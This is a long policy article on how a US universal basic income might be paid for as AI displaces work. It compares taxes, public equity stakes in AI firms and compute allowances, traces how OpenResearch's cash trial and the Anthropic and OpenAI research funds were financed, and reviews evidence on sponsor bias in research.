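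At present, though, capital taxes could not pay for the UBI. The 21% federal tax on corporate profits raised about $450 billion in 2025, which implies taxable profits of a little over $2 trillion, so even a 100% tax would not have raised enough. Workers would also bear some of the tax, because it would lead companies to invest less, making their staff less productive and lowering their pay. The Congressional Budget Office assumes that workers bear about a quarter of the corporate tax. Growiec and colleagues expect heavy use of tax havens unless countries coordinate, because capital can move abroad far more easily than people can.

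A tax on capital gains has a different weakness because owners choose when to pay it. The United States taxes a gain only when the owner sells the asset, and gains on assets held until death escape income tax. A founder whose shares rise by $10 billion can live on loans against them and owe no tax on the gain. Realised gains have recently varied between about $1 trillion and $2 trillion a year, so taxing them would be an unreliable way to fund a monthly payment.

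Companies would find it harder to avoid a consumption tax by moving, because the government collects it where the customer lives. Americans spend about $21 trillion a year, so a tax of about 15% would cover the UBI if it applied to everything. Governments usually exempt things such as rent and health care. If half of all spending were exempt, the rate on the other half would have to be about 30%. Either way, prices would rise by about 15% on average, and the $12,000 would buy only what about $10,400 buys now. The poorest people would still gain if they kept their other benefits, but by less than $12,000.

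Taxes on AI would raise little today. If American customers bought $200 billion of AI services a year, a 10% tax would raise $20 billion, or about $75 per adult. AI companies charge by the number of tokens, small pieces of text that are often parts of words, that their models read and write. Growiec and colleagues find that a tax on tokens could at first reduce inequality more than a general capital tax, because so few people own the leading AI companies. But as AI becomes abundant in their model, its share of income shrinks, so a token tax raises less relative to the size of the economy. Companies could also reduce the tax they owe by setting a low price for tokens and making their profit elsewhere. A tax on chips, robots or data centres would keep raising money for longer because hardware stays scarce, but a country that imposed one alone might drive new data centres abroad.

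The idea of taxing automated labour is older than today's AI. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that Bill Gates suggested in 2017 that robots should be subject to the same income tax as human workers. A tax office would struggle to decide what counts as a robot doing someone's job. For example, a new insurer that opens with 20 staff and a lot of AI has never laid anyone off, but it may take customers from a rival with 2,000 staff. The tax also has two conflicting aims, because the more jobs it saves, the less money it raises for people who lose theirs. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, a tax of 0.28 of a wage per automated task cut automation from 63% of tasks to 35%. It would raise about 10% of the original wage bill (0.28 × 0.35), compared with nearly 18% if firms had not responded.

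For now, only broad taxes on income or consumption could pay for a UBI of this size. If AI moved most income from wages to capital, taxes on capital could raise much more than they do today. A government that wanted to use them would need to work out beforehand how to keep capital from leaving the country.

### Altman's American Equity Fund

A government can also take shares in companies, either once or a little every year, and pay citizens from what it owns. Altman proposed taking shares every year in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. Companies above a certain value would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. An American Equity Fund would distribute both to every adult. He estimated that each adult could receive $13,500 a year within a decade.

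Altman's estimate depends on companies and land becoming much more valuable. Payments of $13,500 to the 250 million adults he assumed add up to about $3.4 trillion, and a 2.5% levy raises that much only if companies and land are worth about $135 trillion. Altman put their value in 2021 at about $80 trillion, assumed it would double, and allowed for the taxes to reduce it somewhat.

Land is the stronger of the two tax bases, since nobody can move it abroad. The levy on companies would be heavy. If a share returns 7% a year, giving up 2.5% of its value leaves the investor with 4.5%, so some investors would prefer companies in other countries. The government could collect the shares without taking cash from companies, but recipients who needed cash for rent would have to sell them. The proposal has not become law.

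### OpenAI's public wealth fund and the offer of 5%

OpenAI returned to public ownership in its April 2026 paper, which proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay the returns to citizens. The Next Web described the fund as partly seeded by contributions from AI companies. But in the passage Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI asks governments and AI companies to settle the funding between them, and doesn't specify who would pay or how much.

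OpenAI calls the ideas in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a web page updated in June, "intentionally early and exploratory." The company reports that it had received more than 400 responses, and it was choosing recipients for research grants on the subject.

In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the US government 5% of the company. Axios described the talks as very preliminary. OpenAI hoped other AI companies would hand over similar stakes, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part. The shares might go into the government's investment accounts for children, known as Trump accounts, or into another fund for households. According to Tom's Hardware, Vice President JD Vance said that President Trump preferred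 equity to cash payouts.

A deal would probably need an act of Congress. The government took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025 under an existing law on chip subsidies, and by July 2026 the stake had risen in value by nearly 400%. Axios pointed out that chip shares in general had risen strongly, so the gain is not a guide to what AI shares would earn. Axios also raised a conflict of interest, because the government was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models, and as a shareholder it would lose money if it held back a profitable one.

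### Sanders's plan for half of the industry

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in June 2026, would give the public a far larger stake. Each company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI would issue enough new shares to give the public 50%. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, halving each existing owner's portion. The public would pay nothing for the shares, and the company would keep its cash. The bill covers companies working on data centres, AI chips and advanced robotics, as well as developers of large models. Companies with other lines of business would first have to split off their AI operations.

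Sanders also wants the public to have a say in how the companies behave. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and choose directors, who could put workers' welfare or public safety ahead of profit. If they did so often, the shares would probably be worth less and pay smaller dividends.

The bill would make 5% of the fund's average value available each year for direct payments and for public services such as health care and housing. It does not require the fund to sell shares to raise this money. But fast-growing companies often reinvest their profits and pay no dividends, and some have no profits at all. Without enough dividends, the fund would have to sell shares or find the cash elsewhere. If it sold 5% of its holdings every year, its 50% stake would shrink to about 30% after ten years.

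Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged the bill unlikely to become law with Republicans in power. It will lapse in January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both houses pass it first.

### What a stake would pay each person

Four numbers determine the payment from any of these funds:

yearly payment per person = share owned × company value × payout rate ÷ population

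The payout rate is the part of the fund's value that it pays out each year. If investments return 7% and the fund pays out 4%, the remaining 3% makes the fund grow. If it pays out more than it earns, it shrinks. For a 5% stake in a company worth $1 trillion, a 4% payout and 340 million people, the formula gives

0.05 × $1 trillion × 0.04 ÷ 340 million ≈ $6

| Stake | Value of the stake | Payout rate | People paid | Payment per person per year |
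|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of one $1 trillion company | $50 billion | 4% | 340 million | $6 |
| 5% of AI companies worth $14 trillion | $700 billion | 4% | 340 million | $82 |
| 50% of the same companies | $7 trillion | 5% | 340 million | About $1,030 |
| Enough for $12,000 per adult | About $80 trillion | 4% | 265 million adults | $12,000 |

The third row reproduces the estimate by Sanders' office in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, which put the payment at more than $1,000 per person if the whole payout went to individuals. The payout from half of the American AI industry would therefore provide roughly one month of a basic income of $12,000 per year. Spending some of the money on housing or schools would reduce the payment.

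Listed companies in the United States were worth roughly $70 trillion in total at the end of 2025, so a fund large enough to pay for a full UBI would have to be worth more than the entire US stock market. If the fund held only 5% of each company, those companies would together need to be worth about $1,600 trillion.

Norway's oil fund is large enough to pay every resident close to a basic income. It holds about $2 trillion for 5.6 million people, or more than $350,000 each, and withdrawing 3% a year would provide over $10,000 per person. The money goes into the government's budget, not to individuals. Norway built the fund from decades of oil and gas revenue, and it has fewer people than many large cities.

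Payments from a fund would also vary from year to year. Alaska's dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the findings in the U.S. Senate bill. If AI shares fell by half, the payment from Sanders's fund would drop from about $1,030 to about $515. Sanders's office argues that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses. Taxpayers would have put in no money, but people who relied on the dividend would lose income.

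### From fixed cash to a share of the machines

Altman has gradually moved from favouring regular cash payments towards favouring shared ownership. In May 2026 he told The Atlantic that fixed payments were not enough because "everybody's got to participate in the upside", according to JBizNews. He described collective ownership as an alternative, which "could be in compute or in equities or something else", Weeks reports in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*.

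A share of the profits can grow along with AI, but under the payout formula, a stake of the size OpenAI has offered would pay almost nothing for many years. A person who loses a job needs rent money that month. Ownership could therefore add to income support, but it could not replace it until the fund was enormous.

Altman's other idea is "universal basic compute", where compute means the processing power that AI models need. TechSpot reports that Altman imagined everyone getting a share of the computing capacity behind GPT-7, a future OpenAI model. People could use their share, resell it or donate it to something like cancer research. Altman gave no further details, so the size of each share is unknown.

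A business owner who received a share of computing capacity might use it to run AI agents and earn money from them. Most people who needed food would sell their share for cash, and the amount they received would be unpredictable. If a share sold for $100 a month and the price of computing then fell by half, the income would fall to $50. Millions of people selling at once could push the price down further. Employers might buy some of the capacity and use it to replace more workers.

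If people received a fixed number of tokens, the tokens would lose market value as AI got cheaper, though people could still use them. A fixed percentage of all computing capacity would instead grow as companies built more data centres. Such a share would work much like universal basic capital, and governments would likewise need to stop people from selling it permanently.

Weeks objects that private schemes of this kind could make people depend on companies instead of giving them rights as citizens. The objection is strongest if the allowance works only on one company's models, because the company could change its terms or prices. A public body that held the capacity and auctioned it could avoid this problem, but paying people the proceeds would then be simpler.

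### What faster growth would change

Growth could make a basic income much cheaper if the payment did not grow too. If average income per adult doubled to $120,000 after inflation and the payment stayed at $12,000, the tax rate needed to fund it would fall from 20% to 10%. Income would take 35 years to double at 2% annual growth and about seven years at 10%. If the payment rose in line with average income, the tax rate would stay at 20%.

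Average income could also double while most wages fell. The 10% rate would then be enough only if the tax covered the capital income that had replaced those wages.

Growth would help a public fund in a similar way. A fund that started with Sanders's $7 trillion, earned 7% a year after inflation and paid out 4% a year would need about 82 years to reach $80 trillion, or 36 years if it paid out nothing until then. With a 14% return and a 4% payout, it would take about 25 years. Returns that high for so long would be extraordinary, though people who argue for a UBI often assume an extraordinary economy. Share prices already include the profits investors expect, so the fund would earn such returns only if AI companies did far better than investors now predict.

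### People in other countries

Under most of these proposals, only Americans would get anything, even though AI companies sell to customers and affect jobs around the world. OpenAI's paper focuses on the United States but, as The Decoder reports, says that the solutions "must ultimately be global". If Sanders's fund divided its $350 billion a year among the world's 8.2 billion people, each would get about $43 a year. Giving everyone in the world the $0.75 a day that GiveDirectly pays in its Kenyan villages would cost about $2.2 trillion a year, less than a UBI for American adults alone.

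A government without large AI companies of its own could tax what its residents buy from foreign ones. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal by Garman (2025) under which a company's contribution to a public capital fund would depend on its sales in the country, so it could not avoid contributing by moving its headquarters. This would suit a rich country that uses a lot of AI, but in a poor country of 50 million people who bought $500 million of AI services a year, a 10% tax would raise $1 per person a year.

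A tax on AI sales would also miss some of the worst losses. If an American bank replaces a call centre in the Philippines with AI, the Philippines loses the wages, but the bank buys the AI in the United States. A Philippine tax on AI sales would collect nothing from that purchase. The American government could tax it, but would have no duty to send the money abroad.

Growiec and colleagues cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument that a world where machines could do all work would need a basic income run globally. No international body has the power to tax companies or people for that purpose. Unless governments created one, payments to people in poorer countries would depend on treaties or on gifts from governments, companies and wealthy donors.

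## How AI companies and their founders fund the research

Gifts from companies and wealthy donors pay for much of the research on basic income. Donors connected with the technology industry appear to have supplied most of the roughly $40 million that participants received in the OpenResearch trial. In 2026, Anthropic promised $200 million for research on preparing for AI's economic effects, and OpenAI made a much smaller set of grants.

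### From Y Combinator to OpenResearch

In 2015, Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, announced a nonprofit for work that startups do badly, such as very long-term research, and promised $10 million of his own money to start it (Altman, 2015, *YC Research*). The following year he offered to pay for a study of basic income. According to *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid* (Ludden, 2024), Altman thought some kind of national payment would probably be necessary as technology eliminated jobs. He wanted to know whether people with a secure income would "sit around and play video games" or create new things, and he also hoped to reduce poverty.

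YC Research began with a small pilot in Oakland, California, to test ways of paying people and collecting data before a larger trial. The pilot was never meant to measure the effects of the payments. The larger trial took place elsewhere, and its payments began in November 2020.

By then YC Research had changed its name to OpenResearch. The organization says it did so in 2020 and that it is independent of Y Combinator. Altman stayed on the board without pay and was one of its three directors in 2023.

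OpenResearch has also worked on subjects besides basic income. Its best-paid staff in 2017 were computer researchers, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Open Research Lab Inc*. In 2020 it was still developing a computing system called Realtalk, according to Impala's *Open Research Lab*. OpenResearch spent about $41.7 million between 2016 and 2024, which includes the computing work but excludes most of the cash that participants received.

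### Who paid the participants

The payments of $1,000 a month to 1,000 people and $50 a month to another 2,000 came to $1.1 million a month, or $39.6 million over three years.

Published accounts disagree about who funded the study. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO's basic income recipients spend more on food* says Altman gave $14 million, Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey $15 million and Sid Sijbrandij, a co-founder of the software company GitLab, $6.5 million. It puts the total distributed at $45 million, which is more than the payments could have cost, so the figure may include other expenses. The University of Toronto, where lead researcher Eva Vivalt works, says OpenAI provided $24 million of almost $40 million in transfers. Scientific American's *Basic Income Gives Money without Strings. Here's How People Spend It* names both OpenAI and Altman as funders, without amounts.

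Tax filings help explain the difference. Most of the cash went through a separate nonprofit, UBI Charitable, whose president, Chris Clark, was also OpenResearch's chief operating officer. Siviq's *Ubi Charitable Inc*, a copy of the nonprofit's 2021 filing, lists grants of about $6.6 million each to CitySquare in Dallas and Heartland Alliance in Chicago. The table combines UBI Charitable's filings with the cost of the trial's payments.

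| Year | Gifts to UBI Charitable | Grants it paid out | Cost of the trial's payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $26.0 million | $3.3 million | $2.2 million |
| 2021 | $5.3 million | $13.2 million | $13.2 million |
| 2022 | $0.1 million | $13.2 million | $13.2 million |
| 2023 | $1.0 million | $4.7 million | $11.0 million |
| 2024 | $1.6 million | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $34.1 million | $34.4 million | $39.6 million |

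The grants in 2021 and 2022 match the cost of the payments to the dollar. In 2023 the money ran short, and UBI Charitable ended the year about $2.3 million in debt. Its grants would cover 87% of the trial's payments, and the filings do not show who paid the remaining $5.2 million.

The public versions of the filings omit donors' names. However, Impala's *OpenAI Inc*, a profile of OpenAI's nonprofit, lists $10.1 million in grants to UBI Charitable, which was 49% of the nonprofit's listed giving. Adding Altman's reported $14 million gives $24.1 million, almost exactly the sum that the University of Toronto attributes to OpenAI, so the university probably combined the two.

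Dorsey and Sijbrandij may also have given through UBI Charitable. Their reported gifts and the $10.1 million from OpenAI's nonprofit total $31.6 million, most of what UBI Charitable received, but that doesn't prove the two men gave through it.

| Source | Amount | What it probably paid for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | $14 million | OpenResearch's running costs | Press reports, and a loan of the same size from an unnamed director |
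| OpenAI's nonprofit | $10.1 million | Payments to participants | Grant records |
| Jack Dorsey | $15 million | Payments to participants | One press report, and the totals above |
| Sid Sijbrandij | $6.5 million | Payments to participants | One press report, and the totals above |
| Public agencies and other grant-makers | Unknown | Study design, data collection and analysis | University of Toronto |

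US public agencies, including the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, helped pay for the data collection that makes this trial more reliable than most. Altman and OpenAI therefore did not fund the whole study.

OpenAI's contribution also came from its nonprofit, mostly before ChatGPT earned any money. UBI Charitable received $2.7 million after 2021, so at least $7.4 million of the $10.1 million must have arrived by the end of 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release. TechCrunch's *The nonprofits accelerating Sam Altman's AI vision* (2023) reported that the original nonprofit kept tens of millions of dollars when OpenAI set up its commercial arm in 2019, and that it spent money on basic income pilots. The nonprofit's tax filings for 2023 and 2024 list "a comprehensive basic income study" among the charitable projects it has sponsored.

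### The loan behind Altman's contribution

Altman's $14 million may have started as a loan. OpenResearch's 2023 tax filing, which Siviq reproduces, lists a loan of $14,071,725 from an unnamed board member for "Operations". The amount matches Altman's reported contribution, and the board had only three members, so he was probably the lender. The interest came to about 1% a year.

The loan probably paid for much more than the trial. OpenResearch already owed $5.3 million at the end of 2016 and $10.2 million at the end of 2019, before anyone in the trial had received $1,000. If most of that debt was the director's loan, the loan also helped fund the computing research and years of preparation. If so, Inside Philanthropy's description of the $14 million as a gift to a basic income study is only partly right.

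Siviq's copy of OpenResearch's 2024 filing shows that the loan was no longer in its accounts by the end of that year. OpenResearch also reported $18.2 million in contributions, up from $0.8 million the year before. The simplest explanation is that the lender cancelled the debt, which would count as a gift, but that does not fit another figure in the filing. American charities report how much of their income over five years came from large private donors, counting only the part of each donor's gifts above 2% of the five-year total. OpenResearch reported $10.3 million, but cancelling a $14.9 million personal loan would have pushed the figure above $14 million.

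Gifts from other public charities do not count towards that figure. Another public charity may have provided the money to repay the loan, or OpenResearch may have misclassified the gift. UBI Charitable reported that only $5.2 million of its $34.1 million in gifts came from large private donors by the same measure, so most of its money probably came through other charities too. Some wealthy people give through charities that manage accounts for them, so even a complete list of donors might name the charity instead of the person.

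### Anthropic's $200 million fund

Anthropic began funding outside economists in June 2025 with Economic Futures awards of $10,000 to $50,000 each, and required researchers to share their findings within six months. A year later, it announced the Economic Futures Research Fund. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*, reported that the company had initially committed $200 million and given few details.

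Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (July 2026) sets out five priorities, only one of which includes regular, unconditional cash payments.

| Priority | Examples of research the fund might support |
|---|---|
| AI in the workplace | Experiments that vary how firms introduce AI, including designs that workers help to develop |
| Moving between jobs | A "fire drill" that rapidly expands training across a whole state |
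| Income support | Changes to unemployment insurance, help for people it leaves out, and longer unconditional income pilots |
| Owning a share of AI's gains | Trials of capital accounts, and dividends for people who live near AI infrastructure |
| Public investment | Guaranteed public jobs, and more staff for schools, libraries and community health |

Most grants will be $5 million to $30 million, though the fund may pay more for an especially promising project. It will not directly fund anything below $1 million. Anthropic says it found many small grants hard to manage. At the usual sizes, $200 million would pay for 7 to 40 projects.

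Universities, research institutes and policy research organisations can apply, as can nonprofits with a record of running large field experiments. Individuals cannot apply on their own behalf. A city charity with no research experience would therefore need a partner, although Anthropic says it would consider an organisation that could manage a group of small pilots. It also wants researchers to publish findings at important stages instead of waiting until the end. That would help governments act sooner, but early results can mislead, as they did in the OpenResearch trial, where gains in mental health did not last.

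The income pilots would address some of the main gaps in existing evidence. Anthropic wants them to last longer than earlier ones, pay at "livable levels", and show how people might fare if income no longer depended on work. Besides employment and spending, researchers would measure wellbeing, family stability, child development, civic participation and how people use their time. The agenda does not say how much a livable payment is or how long a pilot should run.

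A trial that pays people $2,000 a month for five years spends $120,000 on each of them, so a $30 million grant spent entirely on payments would cover 250 people. Even with 500 more people in an unpaid control group, chance could move the estimated effect on employment by about 7 percentage points in either direction. Paying 1,000 people, the number OpenResearch paid, would cost $120 million at this rate, which is more than half the fund.

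A trial that paid everyone in an American town would be even harder to afford. Paying $2,000 a month in a town with 5,000 adults would cost $120 million a year. The fund accepts projects from any country, though, and at the $0.75 a day that GiveDirectly pays in Kenya, $30 million could support 10,000 adults for almost 11 years. Such a trial would reveal more about effects on a whole local economy, but less about what people in rich countries would do with a livable income.

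In late November 2026, the fund's page, Anthropic's *Economic Futures*, listed the five priorities but no awards or pilots. Four months is a short time to choose and set up projects of this size.

### OpenAI's 14 grants

OpenAI has instead offered small grants for short projects. It invited proposals alongside its April 2026 policy paper and asked each applicant which of the paper's ideas the project would "develop, evaluate, or challenge". In August it chose 14 projects from more than 400 submissions. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) puts the total at $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. The cash averages about $71,000 per project. The projects last six months, and OpenAI expects results in 2027.

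Seven of the 14 bear on income, taxes, ownership or help for displaced workers.

| Recipient | Subject |
|---|---|
| Nanyang Technological University, Singapore | How households would respond to government payments |
| Centre for European Policy Studies | Who gains from AI in Europe, and how welfare systems could adapt |
| European Centre for International Political Economy | Wider ownership, including employee shares and public wealth funds |
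| Progressive Policy Institute | Benefits that stay with a person between jobs, and insurance that pays out when an occupation declines |
| Tax Foundation | How AI could change tax revenue, and which taxes would work best |
| Windfall Trust | International working groups on taxes, jobs and welfare |
| American Enterprise Institute, with the Urban Institute | Plans for low, moderate and high levels of job disruption |

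The other seven cover subjects such as energy for data centres, hospital records in Brazil and the risk of AI systems that improve themselves without human control. Chalfant (2026) notes in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* that the American recipients come from across the political spectrum. The American Enterprise Institute, for example, is partnered with the liberal Urban Institute.

None of the 14 projects will pay people a basic income. The closest is the Singapore project, which will use a computer simulation to try to predict the effects of payments. Koh (2026), in *NTU team's AI tool among 14 projects worldwide funded by OpenAI*, reports that the team will receive $100,000, half in cash and half in OpenAI credits. The researchers have spending records from more than a million users of a South Korean budgeting app. They remove names and account numbers, then group similar users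 into profiles so that nobody can match a profile to one person. AI agents use these profiles to simulate how households would react to a policy, such as a $100 voucher for every citizen.

The team plans to compare its simulated spending with how people spent the money South Korea gave out in July and September 2025. This is a sensible test, but people had to spend the money at approved shops by that November. A simulation that predicts how people spend an expiring voucher may still be wrong about how they would respond to a permanent income, especially whether they would work less. The AI models might also have learned the results of the handouts from their training data, which would make the predictions look better than they are.

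A simulation like this could help a government compare many versions of a payment cheaply before testing one. Researchers would still need a trial with real people to know whether its predictions about work, health or family life were right.

### World and other technology donors

Altman also co-founded World, a cryptocurrency project that launched in 2023 as Worldcoin and changed its name the following year. A device called an Orb scans a person's irises to check that they have not joined before, and in many countries new members can then claim free tokens. A worldwide basic income would need a way to stop one person from claiming several payments. World's founders have suggested that their system could do this and might eventually distribute a basic income funded by AI.

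World's link to basic income is still mostly an ambition. World does not pay its members a share of AI companies' profits. Its tokens are worth whatever buyers will pay, so a member can receive the same number each month while their value falls by half. World has set aside about a quarter of all tokens for its investors, developers and the company behind it, who benefit if the price rises. It has no control group, so it cannot show how the money affects people. Regulators have objected to the iris scans, and Kenya suspended new sign-ups in 2023.

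Other technology donors have supported more conventional payments. Dorsey gave $18 million in 2020 to Mayors for a Guaranteed Income, a network of American mayors that promotes city pilots. Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes helped start the Economic Security Project, which helped fund the Stockton pilot. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, gave GiveDirectly $2.4 million in 2012, several years before the charity's basic income trial in Kenya. Google.org later helped fund a trial of $1,000 monthly payments to families in the San Francisco Bay Area who had been homeless.

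These donors do not all share Altman's reason for giving. Ludden reports that Hughes doesn't worry much about mass job losses from AI and supports cash mainly because it gives struggling families stability. Hughes has suggested automatic payments during recessions, a much narrower policy than a UBI.

OpenResearch's next project is a study with GiveDirectly of a guaranteed minimum income in three rural American counties, according to a job listing on Simplify. The counties include Mercer County in West Virginia and Beaufort County in North Carolina. The listing includes no budget or results.

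### How large the sums are

Anthropic's fund is large for this field, equal to about 40% of the $481 million paid out by all the American pilots in Corinth and Mayhew's count. But most of the fund will probably go to other subjects, and research costs will take part of the rest.

Governments can also pay for trials of this size. Los Angeles spent about $38 million on payments in its city pilot, nearly as much as the OpenResearch trial, but its data were worse because far more people dropped out. Good follow-up costs money, and researchers have few places to apply for funding.

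In the early 2020s, the National Science Foundation spent roughly $300 million a year on the social, behavioural and economic sciences, in fields ranging from linguistics to economics. If Anthropic spent its fund over four years, it would provide $50 million a year, about a sixth as much, for a much narrower set of questions. O'Connor (2026), in *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money*, describes the social sciences as "funding-starved", which makes an offer on this scale hard to refuse.

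The sums are small for the companies. OpenAI's revenue was roughly $13 billion in 2025, so the $1 million in cash for its 14 projects equaled about 40 minutes of that year's sales. It was only a tenth of what OpenAI's nonprofit had given UBI Charitable. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025, so its $200 million would equal about eight days of sales. Both companies have grown since then.

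OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, could afford to give much more. Its spending fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to Fortune (2026), but in October 2025 it held a stake in the company worth about $130 billion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reports grants to 208 groups for work such as technology training and mental health support. In March 2026 the foundation pledged $1 billion. Granted AI's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* lists a foundation programme on jobs, skills and AI's economic impact, but gives no amount and says the entry may be out of date.

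Even generous research funding is tiny compared with the cost of a UBI. Anthropic's entire $200 million would pay every American adult a UBI of $12,000 a year for about 33 minutes.

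## What sponsorship does to the research and to the policy debate

Anthropic's $200 million could pay for much of the evidence that governments will use to judge a basic income, though it could not pay for the income itself. AI companies have a large financial stake in how governments respond to job losses, so they may prefer some findings to others. Research on drug companies, cigarette makers and social media platforms suggests that a sponsor's interests can affect results even when nobody falsifies anything.

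### From the choice of question to the press release

A sponsor can influence research before it begins, by choosing the question. American cigarette makers funded the Council for Tobacco Research, which paid for a lot of good science. But *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) reports that most of the council's money went to subjects other than the health effects of smoking.

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, looked for a similar pattern in 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals. In 49% of the papers, at least one author had recently worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. These ties were especially common in research on how users share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms work. The companies may have changed what researchers studied,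 or picked people who already preferred the safer topics. In research on AI and jobs, the equivalent would be a company that paid for studies on compensating displaced workers but not on preventing the displacement.

Study design also matters because different methods can give different answers to the same question. In the OpenResearch trial, payroll records showed a much larger fall in employment than surveys did. A sponsor who wanted favorable results could have made the employment findings look better by paying only for surveys, or the mental health findings look better by ending the trial after a year, and still reported only accurate figures.

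Sponsors also choose whom to fund, so a company can support only researchers whose methods tend to produce results it likes. In the social media research, a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. Abdalla and Abdalla looked at computer scientists at four leading universities. Among those who had written about AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 of 33 had received money from a large technology company. So had 77 of 149 across all of computer science. These figures show that such funding is common, but they don't show that companies single out ethics researchers.

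Companies can also influence academics by controlling data. Uber offered some economists exclusive access to its records and attacked studies that contradicted its claims, according to ProMarket (2022). It also paid for a study co-written by the economist Alan Krueger, according to Axios' *$100K got Uber research published in prestigious outlet* (2022). The study appeared in the National Bureau of Economic Research's working paper series, which is not peer reviewed. OpenResearch's main papers came out in the same series, and publication there is little evidence that a paper is independent.

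Some research results are never published. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with American drug regulators against what medical journals had published. Journals published 37 of the 38 trials that regulators judged favourable. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective.

Publicity can then draw more attention to the findings a sponsor likes. In Bak-Coleman and colleagues' sample, papers with industry ties got about twice as much attention from other researchers, policymakers and the news as papers without them. Company publicity may partly explain this, but so may the companies' exclusive data, which can make papers more interesting.

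### How much sponsorship changes results

The best measurements come from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reviewed 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who paid for them. It found that company-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%). If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 company-funded ones would.

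The company-funded studies did as well as the others on standard quality checks such as random assignment and follow-up, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got the real treatment. A study can therefore pass these checks and still favour its sponsor. The company-funded studies' conclusions were also less likely to match their results.

Sponsorship seems to bias randomised trials less than other study designs. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, combined reviews from medical journals. Among observational studies, in which researchers do not assign the treatment, the odds of a significant result were about 22 times higher when industry funded the study, but the gap was much smaller in randomised trials.

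Evidence about sponsorship in medicine applies only partly to basic income research, because an AI company that funds a cash trial isn't testing its own product, as a drug company does when it funds a drug trial. It is also unclear which result an AI company would want. Good results might reassure people that governments can cope with job losses, but they would also strengthen the case for taxing AI companies to fund the payments. The medical evidence is more relevant when an AI company studies whether its own products take people's jobs.

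Barrios and colleagues also asked economists and members of the American public how much they would trust a paper after learning of a conflict of interest. Trust fell by 28% on average. The size of the fee made little difference, since a consulting payment of $10,000 reduced trust by 37% and one of $1 million reduced it by 44%. Control over data mattered more. When a company supplied private data and kept the right to review the results, trust fell by 52%, but it rose by 12% when the company gave up that right. These figures measure suspicion, which may be greater or smaller than the real bias.

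Barrios and colleagues use a model to turn lost trust into lost value, and a simplified version shows how it works. Suppose a policy has a 50% chance of working. Independent studies detect a real benefit 80% of the time, and report a benefit that does not exist 5% of the time. If one of them reports success, the chance that the policy works rises to

0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.05) = 94%

Now suppose a sponsor's influence turns 30% of the disappointing results into reported successes. A policy that works then gets a favourable report 86% of the time (0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20), and one that does not work gets one 33.5% of the time (0.05 + 0.30 × 0.95). After a favourable report, the chance that the policy works is

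0.86 ÷ (0.86 + 0.335) = 72%

A favorable result from the sponsored study raises a reader's confidence that the policy works from 50% to 72%, about half the increase from an independent study, which would raise it to 94%. After a disappointing result, the chance that the policy does not work is 83% whoever paid for the study, because the sponsor's influence removes the same share of correct and mistaken disappointing results. Readers can therefore trust a sponsored result more when it goes against the sponsor's hopes.

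### OpenResearch's record

The OpenResearch trial did not produce a flattering result for Sam Altman or OpenAI, whether or not they sought one. Altman hoped cash would help people through job losses, but the trial found that recipients worked less, did not get better jobs and were no healthier after three years. Vivalt and colleagues reported all of this in the first versions of their papers, and later versions gave a larger estimate of the fall in employment.

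The trial also had several protections against interference. Vivalt and colleagues registered it with the American Economic Association and list their later changes to the plan in an appendix. Four of the employment paper's six authors work at universities. Nothing suggests that Altman, a major donor, influenced the analysis, but the other two authors work at OpenResearch, which he helped to govern. ProPublica's copies of its tax filings still list him as a director in 2024.

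Registered plans also let outsiders notice missing results. One plan, by Miller, Bartik and colleagues, covers concentration, self-control, and attitudes to time and risk. OpenResearch's documentation page lists no separate paper on these outcomes, although the employment paper reports that recipients became more willing to take financial risks. Researchers often take years to publish everything from a large trial, so the lack of one is not evidence that anyone hid a result.

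OpenResearch has released three years of survey data from all 3,000 participants, according to its home page, *What would happen if we asked bigger questions?* Other researchers can use the data to check the survey findings, but the payroll findings are probably harder to check because states usually restrict access to individual earnings records.

Disclosure is the weakest point. The employment paper's acknowledgements list the National Science Foundation and "private donors" but do not name Altman or OpenAI. Their involvement was public knowledge, but readers should be able to learn who funded a paper from the paper itself. Such omissions are common. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 42% of the social media papers that declared no competing interests had industry ties their authors should have disclosed.

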